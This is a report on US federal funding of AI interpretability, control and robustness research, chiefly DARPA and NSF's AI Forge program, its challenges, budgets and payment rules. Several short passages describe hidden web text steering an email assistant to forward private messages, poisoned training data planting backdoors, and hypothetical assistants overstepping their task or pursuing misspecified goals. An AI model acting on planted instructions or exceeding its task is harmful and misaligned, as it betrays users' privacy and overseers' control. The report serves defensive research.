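# US federal funding of AI interpretability and robustness research: DARPA programs, grants, prizes and hackathons

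## Terms, agencies and the ways federal research money is paid out

The US government funds research on understanding artificial intelligence (AI) systems, keeping them under human direction and hardening them against attack. Universities, companies and nonprofit laboratories do most of the work. The money comes from several agencies, most prominently the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, which opened a program on explainable AI in 2017 and has since run others on attacking and defending AI systems. The intelligence agencies have funded work on hidden flaws in models, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded university research across the field. Besides contracts and grants, agencies have tried prize competitions, which pay for results that meet published criteria, and hackathons, short events where participants build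 or test something for a set task.

### Interpretability, control and robustness

The agencies' current vocabulary comes from DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a research program that DARPA and NSF began that year.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can accurately understand how an AI model reaches its outputs. They can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, or study how its behavior changes when its inputs change. Accuracy is the hard part. Suppose a bank's model turns down a mortgage application, and the loan officer asks why. The officer gets a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts, but the model actually based its decision on the zip code. DARPA warns that automating explanations risks "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that leave people trusting a system too much. It wants methods that identify which internal mechanism caused a decision, whereas many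 existing methods show only that some feature of the input mattered.

DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent and that people can correct or stop. For example, an email assistant asked to clear out old newsletters might start deleting receipts as well. Control would include the training that makes the assistant ask first, the permissions that keep it out of the receipts folder, and a stop command that works at once. Many AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that hold even if the model is actively trying to get around them. DARPA's usage includes these safeguards (one of its research challenges is to design sandboxes for agents that may not be trustworthy), but it also covers making the model itself steerable, which those researchers would more likely call alignment.

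Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. A car lacks it if someone can make the car misread a stop sign by sticking tape on the sign in a pattern chosen to fool the camera. Misreading the sign in fog is an ordinary reliability problem. More test drives in fog won't protect the car from the tape, because an attacker looks for whatever the tests missed. Attackers can also act earlier, by slipping doctored examples into the training data to plant a backdoor (or trojan), a behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

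In practice these subjects overlap. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling an email assistant to forward private messages, and the assistant might obey. Better robustness would have stopped the attack, better control would have limited the damage, and anyone investigating afterwards would need interpretability.

### Why agencies pay for it

AI companies do their own interpretability and robustness research, so the argument for federal money depends on what they neglect. DARPA's argument starts with military use. National security agencies need AI systems that work where mistakes can kill people, act faster than a human overseer can follow, respect privacy boundaries, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. DARPA reasons that little of this is profitable in the near term, so companies don't concentrate on it and it stays "underfunded and under-explored".

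DARPA's claim that this research is "underfunded" is more convincing for some problems than for others. DARPA lists a need for agents that can work across databases at different levels of classification without leaking information between them, which hardly any commercial product requires. But hospitals and banks also want to know why an agent went wrong on step 40 of a task, and companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to find out. DARPA gives no figures for what companies spend, so its claim is a judgment rather than a measurement.

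The White House had made a related case a year earlier in America's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025 and archived in plain text as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). According to the plan, technologists know at a high level how large language models work, but often can't explain why a model produced a specific output. That makes any given system hard to predict, which in turn makes advanced AI hard to use in defense or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The research is therefore meant to let the government use AI more.

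Two recommendations in the passage matter most here. One is to launch a technology development program, led by DARPA in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". AI Forge is the agencies' answer to it. The other asks the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners to coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative", in which the best people from US academia would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. (A further item, between the two, would make the same research subjects a priority in the next national AI research plan.)

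A DARPA program pays people to invent methods over months or years, while participants in a hackathon apply existing skills to existing systems and may find flaws within days. The passage gives no funding amount or deadline for either, and it doesn't define "use control".

### The agencies

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers typically serve for a few years. Each picks a problem, writes a call for proposals and pays outside teams, which DARPA calls "performers", to work on the problem for a limited time. DARPA also funds "seedlings", small early projects meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt", and challenges with prizes of up to $10 million. Its parent department, previously called the Department of Defense, has used the name Department of War since September 2025.

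The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), under the Director of National Intelligence, is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA and works in much the same way. Its main contribution to this field is a program on detecting backdoors.

NSF is the main federal funder of university computer science. It has no military mission and mostly responds to ideas that researchers propose. CAISI is a much smaller body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models and writes guidance, and it contributes technical knowledge and company contacts to joint projects more than money. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and its name changed again in 2026 to include the words "Super Intelligence" (CAISSI).

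The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers, and its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. In the AGORA text, the department invests with NSF in secure testbeds for AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, is a minor funder of AI research. It appears in this report mainly as a prospective partner in the hackathon and a future user of any methods that work.

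### Four ways of paying

Research often fails, and the four payment methods differ mostly in who bears the cost when it does and in how long researchers must wait for their money.

DARPA usually starts with a broad agency announcement, which describes a problem and invites proposals for solving it. Technical reviewers judge each proposal on its merits, whereas bidders for an ordinary government purchase compete to meet a specification. Federal procurement rules allow broad agency announcements for basic and applied research that isn't tied to buying a particular system. Some stay open for months. DARPA's *TTO Office Wide (OW) BAA* (2025), from the office that handles aircraft, ships and other military platforms, appeared in June 2025 and accepted initial summaries until April 2026. Other announcements serve a single program and close within weeks.

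An agency uses the announcement to choose which proposals to fund, and it can then fund them through several kinds of agreement. DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER*, the call for a program on attacking and testing battlefield AI, offered either a procurement contract or an "other transaction". An August 2026 announcement from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office also allows cooperative agreements, which are similar to grants except that the agency stays closely involved.

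If the award is a contract, it normally reimburses costs. The performer promises its best effort, bills the government as the work proceeds (often monthly) and recovers its allowable costs, plus a fee if it is a company. If the idea doesn't work, the government still covers these costs. DARPA limits its exposure by dividing programs into phases and declining to fund the next phase for teams that miss their targets.

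NSF usually funds research through grants. A researcher proposes a project, outside scientists review it, and a program officer recommends whether to fund it. By law, a grant supports a public purpose rather than buying something for the government, so the researcher has no product to deliver. NSF commits the money at the start or in yearly installments, and the university draws cash as it spends. The agency bears practically all the risk of failure, because a grantee whose hypothesis proves false owes a report but no refund. The agency also gives up most of its say over the direction of the research. An NSF program officer can't readily tell a grantee in year two to drop one method and try another, although DARPA program managers routinely give such instructions.

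An other-transaction agreement is so named because the law defines it as something other than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress first gave DARPA the power to make these agreements in 1989. Sections 4021 and 4022 of title 10 of the US Code now cover research and prototypes respectively. Most procurement rules don't apply, which matters to software companies whose accounting practices don't meet federal audit requirements. The parties negotiate many terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. A model agreement from DARPA has separate articles on payment, patent rights, data rights and foreign access to the technology.

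The government commonly pays performers fixed amounts as they reach agreed milestones, which splits the risk. A team that overruns its budget covers the difference, and one that misses a milestone may lose that payment, but it keeps what it has already earned. The government can also ask performers to contribute their own resources. DARPA warns in its call for DICE, a program on decentralized AI, that other-transaction agreements may require this.

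Prizes reverse the order of events. Under section 3719 of title 15, which came out of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, the head of any federal agency may run a prize competition to stimulate innovation that could advance the agency's mission. The whole purse must be in hand, through an appropriation or a written commitment from an outside funder, before the agency announces the contest. Awarding more than $1 million in cash takes the approval of the agency's head, and a purse above $50 million takes 30 days' notice to Congress. Cash can go only to US citizens and permanent residents, or to entities that are incorporated and mainly based in the United States. The government gets no rights in a winner's intellectual property without written consent. (The Pentagon also has a prize law of its own, section 4025 of title 10.)

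Entrants in a prize competition cover their own costs and are paid only at the end, if they win. A team that narrowly loses may have spent a year's salaries with no return, which tends to favor people who already have a salary or a backer. Agencies sometimes reduce this risk by paying promising teams at an intermediate stage. A prize appears to carry little risk for the government, which owes no prize money if nobody meets the criteria, though it still pays for judges, test systems and staff.

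The remaining risk is in the criteria, because an agency that offers a prize has to decide in advance what counts as success and how to measure it, and entrants will build to the scoring rule. This is feasible for finding software bugs, since a program either crashes or doesn't. It's much harder for interpretability, because the field has no agreed test of whether an explanation accurately describes the model, and DARPA is still calling for rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks to measure whether the methods work. A program manager can revise the measure partway through a contract, but a prize sponsor who does so changes the rules for entrants who are spending their own money.

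### Authorization and appropriation

Agencies cannot use any of these instruments to pay out more than Congress has provided. Congress provides money in two steps, which news reports often confuse. An authorization act creates or continues a program, sets its rules and states how much may go to it, but does not fund it. An appropriation act gives the agency legal authority to commit money. For the Pentagon, these are the annual National Defense Authorization Act and the defense appropriations act. A program can have a large authorization but no appropriation, in which case it can do little.

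The president's budget request comes before both and is not binding. Congress usually enacts a different amount, as one DARPA budget line shows. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, an entry in a commercial budget database, lists the fiscal 2026 request for DARPA's basic research line as $360.5 million. Congress enacted $345.1 million, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the department's research budget lines. The line also received $12.5 million from Public Law 119-21, the July 2025 budget reconciliation act, which provided defense money outside the annual bills.

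Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Congress had passed neither the authorization act nor the appropriation for that year when the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reviewed the weapons and research request.

### Federal totals for AI research

The broadest public count comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (May 2026), a White House report to Congress. It puts the fiscal 2026 request for AI research and development at just over $2.8 billion. About $1.8 billion of that is for "core" AI research, and the rest is the AI share of work that agencies file under other headings, such as robotics or data management.

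| Millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| Department of Energy, including nuclear security | 351.6 | 481.0 | 395.6 |
| Department of War, excluding DARPA | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| National Institutes of Health | 290.3 | 289.2 | 171.9 |
| NIST, including CAISI | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 15.6 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
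| Other agencies | 306.2 | 227.3 | 215.9 |
| Core AI research | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work under other headings | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| All AI research | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The last column of the bottom row shows the president's request, so it would be premature to read the one-year drop of a third as a cut in actual spending. The National Science and Technology Council attributes part of the drop to a search for savings, but it also notes that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed the request. Congress had already settled the year's regular appropriations for the main research agencies by the time of the May report, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* records, but the May report still lists the request.

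Interpretability, control and robustness have no row or column of their own, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in safety research. The supplement mentions them once, by name or in similar terms, in a focus area on the security and resilience of AI systems that also covers defense against AI-driven cyberattacks. It gives no dollar figure for that focus area. The classification rules divide the work further. NITRD, the interagency program that compiles the figures, counts security problems unique to AI as core AI research, but puts general cybersecurity under a cybersecurity heading and broad questions of human-machine interaction under a third. A study of whether analysts understand a model's explanations could plausibly fall under either core AI research or human-machine interaction.

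The amount could also exceed $2.8 billion. IARPA takes part in the interagency program but has no row in the tables, and the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) makes clear that the count leaves out classified work. That earlier report does have a category for the safety and security of AI systems, and it marks 11 of 21 agencies and offices as active in it, including DARPA, NSF, NIST and both research arms of the Energy Department. Each active agency gets the same X, regardless of how many projects it has or how large they are.

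DARPA's total budget is public, but it doesn't show how much goes to interpretability and robustness research. The Department of War requested $5.04 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, compared with $4.79 billion in 2026 (including $467 million from the reconciliation act) and $4.41 billion in 2025. If DARPA received roughly the $241.8 million requested for core AI research in 2026, AI research made up about a twentieth of its budget that year.

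The budget lines beneath the total have become harder to follow. Until 2025 they were named after technologies, such as Information and Communications Technology, which received $353 million that year. Since 2026 most of the applied research lines have been named after military purposes. The largest in the 2027 request is "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics" at $1.62 billion, followed by "Warfighting Performance" at $364 million and "Access and Awareness" at $110 million. The list gives no amounts for individual programs, which the Pentagon describes in separate justification books, when it does so publicly. Anyone who wants a figure for interpretability or robustness has to add up individual programs and awards, where the agencies have published amounts.

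## AI Forge: the joint DARPA and NSF program begun in 2026

AI Forge pays university teams to spend up to a year on AI problems that matter to the military and intelligence agencies. The teams are to use models and computing power from the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). DARPA leads the program, NSF co-leads it, and CAISI works closely with both. In 2026 they issued two lists of research challenges and ran one round of applications. As of late November, the program's public website had not named any funded projects.

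### From a January workshop to the first applications

The agenda came out of a workshop in January 2026. DARPA invited eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other government officials, including some from NSF and NIST. They agreed on a list of research problems, and DARPA also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the AI Action Plan. DARPA's descriptions of the workshop don't mention university researchers, who were to do the research. DARPA's report doesn't name the eight companies.

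Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, gives the reasoning behind this mix in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), his slides for an August conference talk. He argues that companies have enormous computing power but concentrate on a narrow range of research, while universities study a wider range but can't afford to work at that scale. Some national security problems need both scale and breadth, and he writes that the market "will not solve this organically".

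On June 1, DARPA and NSF published the list of 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. The same day, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute, in a request titled *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university had three weeks to submit a single response of at most eight pages, authorized by its vice president for research, its provost or someone of similar rank. Respondents had to describe their computing facilities and past work and rank the three areas by interest. DARPA also asked whether they had ever signed a subcontract with federal terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, what usually delayed them. It warned that advisers from frontier AI companies might read the replies.

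The one-response rule created extra work for research offices. In *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for example, the University of Colorado Boulder's campus office asked researchers in relevant fields about their expertise, infrastructure and past performance so it could assemble a joint reply.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses and presents them as validation of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. They are weaker evidence of demand than that, because an eight-page response is little work for a chance at a million dollars or more, and universities might have worried about missing later rounds if they didn't respond. By late August the program's website listed 129 participating institutions, including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as well as smaller places such as Dakota State and Central Connecticut State. Stanford, Princeton and the University of Washington, which have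 some of the country's strongest AI departments, were not listed.

DARPA and NSF set up what they call a forum for AI Forge. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that does technical work for defense and intelligence agencies, administers it. Riverside issues calls, collects submissions and signs a subcontract with each winning university, so the project teams have no direct agreements with DARPA or NSF. GovSignals, a company that makes software for government contracting, runs the website. A Governing Council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead, chooses the projects.

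Marge's slides also describe a Scientific Advisory Board for frontier AI companies and a National Security Advisory Board for security agencies. According to Marge, the companies provide model credits and computing power in return for intellectual property, early software and access to talent. The agencies provide problems, use cases and realistic data in return for demonstrations and prototypes.

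DARPA hypothesizes that "pre-competitive" research, on problems that companies share and don't compete over, can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. NSF states the same idea more strongly, as a "principle", though nobody has tested it yet. The first cycle of applications ran over the summer, and by late August GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed it as closed.

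### The three research thrusts

The interpretability "thrust", one of DARPA's three, focuses mainly on people who operate a system and need to know when it is about to fail. One challenge is to trace a failure that surfaces only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. Another is to track an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory closely enough to audit them. DARPA also wants software that generates explanations automatically, adapts them to different users and keeps checking that they are true. A further challenge, which is really about evaluation, is to judge AI-generated science once models surpass the experts who would normally check it.

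The control thrust covers AI systems from development through use. It includes research on how developers build human intent into a model and track the components and updates that go into a system. It also covers limiting what an agent may do, correcting it while it runs, and testing it to predict how it will behave in real use.

The robustness thrust covers training data and attackers who probe a system repeatedly, perhaps with their own AI. It also covers groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, and models that keep learning from new data after deployment. DARPA wants benchmarks credible enough for the officials who decide whether a system may go into service.

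Three of the challenges show how far the agencies' requests go beyond what researchers can do now.

### Causal interpretability that predicts failures

Suppose a model that scans aerial photographs for missile launchers flags one, and an analyst asks why. A common type of tool highlights the pixels that most affected the score. If the highlighted patch covers both a vehicle and the muddy tracks behind it, the analyst can't tell whether the model relied on the vehicle or the mud.

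A researcher can test whether the model relies on the tracks by changing its internal activity. The researcher first locates a pattern of activity that seems to represent the tracks, then runs the same photograph through the model again, replacing only that pattern with the one from a photograph without tracks. If the launcher score falls sharply, the model was relying on the tracks. The researcher can then predict that the model will miss launchers parked on concrete and flag farm trucks in wet fields, and test this on new photographs. If the prediction holds, the operators know where not to trust the model before they rely on it.

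DARPA wants methods that can do this for working systems in "mission-critical settings". It also wants to know how the mechanisms behind a decision behave under stress and shift during operation. It regards the academic results so far as promising proofs of concept. A secondary use is in science, where the same tools, applied to a model trained on chemical data, for example, might reveal concepts that chemists don't have yet.

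This procedure is hard to scale up. A large model may have more than one mechanism that can produce the same answer, so switching off the one it normally uses may change nothing. An intervention can also push the model into an internal state that never arises in practice, in which case the result is weak evidence about its ordinary behavior. Finally, someone has to guess which pattern to examine, which is manageable for one decision about launchers but not for a model that does thousands of things.

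Asking for predictions is still a sensible way to set the problem. Many explanations sound right, and an analyst has no easy way to choose between them. If the analyst can also use an explanation to predict which photographs the model will get wrong, the Governing Council can check at the end of a project whether those predictions were right.

### Models that defer when they are uncertain

DARPA's challenge on "verifiable steerability", part of the control thrust, concerns models that detect when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a person for help.

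DARPA traces many AI failures to a mismatch of intent. In goal misspecification, developers train the model on the wrong measure. A supply-planning model scored on cost per delivery might hold back blood supplies until the truck is full, because the score doesn't include urgency. In goal misgeneralization, the measure is right, but the model learns a goal that only happened to match it in training. If every urgent order in the training data came from the main hospital, the model may learn to rush all of that hospital's orders and leave a field clinic waiting.

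Filters and rules around the model catch some of these errors, but DARPA considers such safeguards too brittle and wants caution built into the model. It suggests advanced fine-tuning, built-in estimates of uncertainty, and representation engineering, which adjusts the internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts.

DARPA has asked for models that seek help when the stakes are high. To do this, a model would have to estimate the probability *p* that its planned action is correct, the cost *L* of a wrong action and the cost *c* of interrupting a person. Under a simple rule, it should ask whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. If an interruption costs $20 and a mistake costs $1,000, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 98%. If a mistake would cost $100,000, the threshold rises to 99.98%. A model that is 99% confident should therefore act in the first case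 and ask in the second.

The rule depends entirely on *p*. If a model is calibrated, about 98% of the decisions it rates at 98% turn out to be correct. If it reports 99% but is right only 90% of the time, then in the $1,000 case it calculates the expected cost of acting alone as $10 instead of $100, and it goes ahead when it should have deferred. Developers can measure calibration on past cases, but a model that is well calibrated in familiar conditions can become badly overconfident in new ones, where deferring matters most.

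Errors about goals are harder still. The supply model may be right, with 99% confidence, that waiting for a full truck minimizes cost, but it has not accounted for the fact that the commander cares more about the blood than about cost. Besides its uncertainty about the facts, the model therefore needs to estimate its uncertainty about what people want, which nobody has a standard way to measure.

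This challenge is also somewhat at odds with DARPA's case for the program, which stresses systems that act faster than people can oversee them. Stopping to ask is useful only if somebody has time to answer, and if a model asks too often, its annoyed operators will switch the feature off. A team can at least test for both failures, in line with DARPA's demand for "verifiable evidence", by counting the needless questions and the mistakes that a question would have prevented.

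### Resilience to poisoned training data

The training-data challenge in the robustness thrust is based on DARPA's view that guaranteeing the integrity of all training data is "likely intractable". Developers train large models on text from across the internet, and an attacker can slip in files that look statistically normal but plant a backdoor. According to DARPA, a very small and constant number of files can be enough.

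If an attacker needs only a constant few hundred files, whatever the size of the dataset, then making the dataset ten times as large just makes those files ten times rarer and so harder to find. Larger datasets would offer some protection if the attacker had to corrupt a fixed percentage of the data, because that would require planting more files.

DARPA therefore asks researchers to assume that some of the data is bad and to limit the harm. One suggestion is to put a provable bound on how much any subset of the data can influence the model. A known method for simple classifiers illustrates such a guarantee. The developer divides the training data into 100 parts, assigning each file to a part by a fixed rule, then trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the 100 classifiers vote. A poisoned file lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 classifiers label an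 image "ship" and 30 label it "not ship", an attacker would have to change 20 votes to force a tie, so 19 poisoned files can't alter the result, however the attacker designed them.

The drawback is that each classifier learns from only 1% of the data. This would badly weaken a frontier model, whose abilities come from training one very large system on all the data. Voting also works poorly for long written answers, because 100 models would write 100 different texts. Any team that takes up this challenge would need a guarantee that still holds for very large models, or would have to settle for weaker evidence.

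DARPA lists two other approaches. Researchers could change the training method so that a few odd examples have less effect, or they could build behavioral tests sensitive enough to reveal a backdoor even if nobody finds the files that caused it. DARPA also asks each team to specify the attack it has in mind. Crude contamination of web pages is a different problem from files that an expert has optimized to do damage. The stage of training at which the bad data enters also matters. Datasets for the last stages are usually small enough for people to inspect more closely, but each example may also affect the model more.

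### One application, from abstract to demonstration

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the rules a professor at a state university would follow to seek the program's funding for a test of whether models defer when they should.

The university must belong to the forum, which it can join without an existing federal contract. When a cycle opens, Riverside Research posts the call to members. The professor's first competition is then on campus, because each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, addressed to one challenge. If several arrive from the same place, the reviewers evaluate the first one that meets the formal rules and disregard the rest. (DARPA's June request worked the other way round and counted only the latest version.)

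The abstract may be up to five pages. The professor also has to supply CVs, an estimate of staff and computing needs, a disclosure of existing intellectual property, a form on foreign participants and a letter of endorsement from the university administration. None of these counts toward the limit. Everything goes by email to Riverside, which passes it to the Governing Council.

The council invites some of the applicants to a Pitch Day, where the professor or a co-leader presents the idea, preferably in person and at the university's expense. After the council makes its final choice, Riverside informs the winners and losers and negotiates a subcontract with each winner. The project then runs for 12 months, and the professor must spend at least 20% of working time on it throughout. At the end, the team demonstrates its results to the Governing Council.

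Under the published procedure, every member university can compete, and submissions undergo a technical review. This is more conventional than what Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, described in June, when it argued that this kind of forum "sidesteps normal merit review". It reasoned that a standing pool of universities, vetted in advance, could receive projects without the usual months of delay between a call and an award, and that managers could change the mix of teams along the way. The larger departure from NSF practice is that a council led by DARPA makes the decisions instead of NSF's program officers.

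Each member can submit only one abstract per cycle, although Berkeley may have a dozen groups that could contribute to these challenges and a small college may have one. This keeps the process fast, since the council's 129 members can submit at most 129 abstracts. But it also means that university administrators choose which idea to submit, and the council never learns which ones they turned down. Researchers can get around the limit by joining any number of other universities' submissions as co-leaders.

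### Money, models, licenses and eligibility

In June, DARPA told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. If a university charges 55% overhead on all direct costs, about $970,000 is left for research. That could pay for part of a professor's salary, two or three postdoctoral researchers and several graduate students for a year.

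The projects are worth somewhat more than the cap suggests, because applicants leave computing out of the main cost total. They estimate their computing or model credit needs separately, with no fixed ceiling per project. In the first cycle, teams were to use frontier models through the cloud and could not host them on their own machines.

The June announcements give no total budget, and DARPA said only that it expected "several" awards a year. Even six awards at the cap would leave AI Forge a small program. They would cost $9 million, less than 4% of the $241.8 million that the president requested for DARPA's core AI research in 2026.

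Universities have to share what they produce. DARPA said in June that any institution unwilling to accept this should not respond. The first-cycle rules encourage the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software and grants users the contributors' relevant patent rights. Other permissive licenses need government approval. The policy makes it easy for companies and agencies to adopt the results, but it also lets foreign militaries download the same defenses. Security researchers generally accept that tradeoff because they think a defense that works only while it stays secret isn't a good one. The tradeoff is harder to accept for tools that find weaknesses, because they also help attackers.

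The rules bar national laboratories, federally funded research and development centers, and university-affiliated research centers, all of which do a great deal of defense research. The university-affiliated centers include the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which the university runs mainly for the government. Some universities may have expected to work with such centers on their projects, because in June DARPA had asked them to list any agreements they had with the centers as a source of engineering help for large-scale AI research. Companies can't lead a project, but they can join one with Riverside's approval.

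Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can be the technical lead but can't hold the title of co-leader. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a justification form, upload two identity documents, and get approval before taking part in the pitch phase. International students make up a large share of doctoral students in computing, so in many laboratories this paperwork will apply to half the team or more.

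### The second list of challenges

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months, and a second list followed in the fall. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges, down from 15, and a fourth thrust called AI Assurance. It also uses CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table pairs each new challenge with the June challenges it most resembles, judging by title and subject.

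| Second-cycle challenge | Closest challenges in the June list |
|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | |
| Predict emerging failure | Causal interpretability |
| Establish causal accountability | Causal interpretability; long-horizon failures; auditing of agents |
| **Control** | |
| Enforce authorized bounds | Sandboxing; runtime control |
| Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Verifiable steerability |
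| Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | None with this focus |
| **Adversarial robustness** | |
| Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive adversaries; multi-agent defense |
| Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Training data compromise; multi-agent defense |
| **Assurance** | |
| Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise | Evaluation for scientific discovery |
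| Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive evaluation; credible benchmarks |

Most of the change is consolidation. Scientific evaluation has moved from interpretability, where it never fitted well, and is now grouped with the other questions about when people may trust a result. Three of the June challenges have no obvious successor: automated explanation at scale, the provenance of AI components, and continual learning.

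The new challenge on autonomous research is the clearest response to developments in AI. In June, DARPA mentioned research by AI systems mainly as one application for secure containment. Marge's August slides listed models from February 2026 under the heading "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. By the fall, the control of autonomous research had become a separate challenge.

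The robustness thrust also has a new emphasis on recovering from attacks. Its guiding question in the second list is whether people can keep a system working as adversaries adapt and "restore secure operations after compromise or disruption". In June, DARPA concentrated on stopping attacks or limiting their effects, and it hoped for multi-agent systems that an adversary would be "architecturally incapable" of turning toward catastrophe. Planning for recovery is more modest and probably more realistic, given how often attackers have broken published defenses for AI models.

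### Awards and the October schedule

In late August the platform showed no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes. This was not unusual, since the first cycle had closed recently and the process still included Pitch Day and contract negotiations. In late October, however, DARPA's program page named no projects and still described the forum as something that DARPA and NSF "will establish". The platform's front page showed no awards on November 25.

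More than a month after October 23rd, the same front page still said that the next schedule "will be published on October 23rd". GovSignals had said in August that the schedule would appear on the vendor portal, which requires an account, so member universities may have received it even though the public page was not updated. The dates of the second cycle are therefore not public. GovSignals expects calls about every six months, which would put the second in the winter of 2026–27.

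The same explanation could apply to the awards, since Riverside informs applicants directly and a university may be negotiating or already working without any announcement. The program promises open results and a public record of its projects, but outsiders can't yet tell how many there are, what they cost or which challenges they address.

### Objections to the design

AI Forge projects can last up to twelve months, which is very little time for what DARPA calls foundational research. A doctorate in computer science takes five years or more, and a team that has to recruit a postdoctoral researcher may lose several months before the work begins. Each project also has to end in a demonstration, which favors ideas that are already partly developed. Marge defends the pace by arguing that AI companies iterate quickly while government procurement is rigid and takes years, and that AI Forge needs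 "6-month venture cycles" to keep up. The six months are the interval between competitions. DARPA describes the projects as high-risk, so it presumably expects some to fail, and a university can bring a revised idea to a later cycle.

That reply is convincing for some of the challenges. In a year, a good team could build a benchmark for deferral or test an existing interpretability method on a larger model. But DARPA's causal interpretability challenge aims to establish "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", and nobody is going to do that in a year. A series of one-year projects might do it if successful teams could continue, but the published rules don't guarantee renewal.

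Others might worry that AI is moving too fast even for an agenda that DARPA revises twice a year. According to Marge's slides, new models no longer arrive "once every couple of years" or even annually. The first projects address problems chosen at the January 2026 workshop. A team that started on September 1 of that year would demonstrate its results twenty months after the workshop. DARPA would have revised the list of problems at least twice by then, but the revisions affect only new projects.

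DARPA can answer that it updates the list for this reason, and the new challenge on autonomous research shows that the updates are substantive. Several of the underlying problems also stay relevant for years. Researchers were studying poisoned data and overconfident models years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and they haven't solved either problem. The experiments are at greater risk, because a team may spend eight months analyzing a model that its maker then retires, and a detailed account of that model's internal mechanisms may not apply to the next one. Teams that test their methods on several models from the start will be best protected against this.

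Access to those models depends on the companies that provide the credits, and no public document commits them to a particular amount or specifies what happens if one of them withdraws. Commercial cloud services also normally return a model's output but hide its internal activity. Researchers can still study long-horizon failures this way, because that challenge rules out access to internals anyway. The causal experiments described above, however, require reading and altering the model's internal states. Unless the companies grant special access, teams running those experiments will have to use models with published weights and then argue that the results apply to frontier models.

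DARPA tells companies that taking part will raise their credibility in national security, align them with government policy and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. They also gain early access to software and to potential recruits. These are good reasons to join an advisory board and hand out credits, but weaker reasons to open a valuable model to outsiders looking for its flaws. The offer to shape verification is also a little worrying, because it gives companies influence over the tests their own products will have to pass. Open licensing offers some protection, since a company can't suppress a method once the university has released it.

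The last objection is that military needs shape the research questions. Almost all of the 13 government sponsors on the platform's list are military or intelligence bodies, and universities joined after the agenda was complete. The influence shows more in the wording of the challenges than in their subjects. Several call for safeguards that work "without degrading" mission performance. If a team found that a safe system has to be noticeably slower, that would be an important result, but it would not meet the challenge as written. On models that keep learning in the field, DARPA "takes the position" that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks only how to secure them. An independent researcher might first have asked whether the military should use such models at all.

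Supporters reply that the benefits will spread. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said in NSF's announcement that the program would serve national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". That is plausible for much of the list. Hospitals need models that consult a doctor when they should, everyone who trains models on web data has to worry about poisoning, and the licenses would let them use whatever the teams produce. There is also an argument for letting the military set the problems. The armed forces are adopting these systems anyway, and they are more likely to use safety methods designed around their needs than methods from a laboratory that has never seen a military system. But this works only if the program is free to publish inconvenient results. The Governing Council would answer much of the criticism if it funded a project on continual learning and then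 published a finding that nobody can yet do it safely.

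## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017–2021

Before AI Forge, DARPA had already tried to make AI systems explain their decisions. Its Explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from May 2017 to 2021, paid 12 research teams to build such systems and test whether the explanations helped users.

### Goals, teams and money

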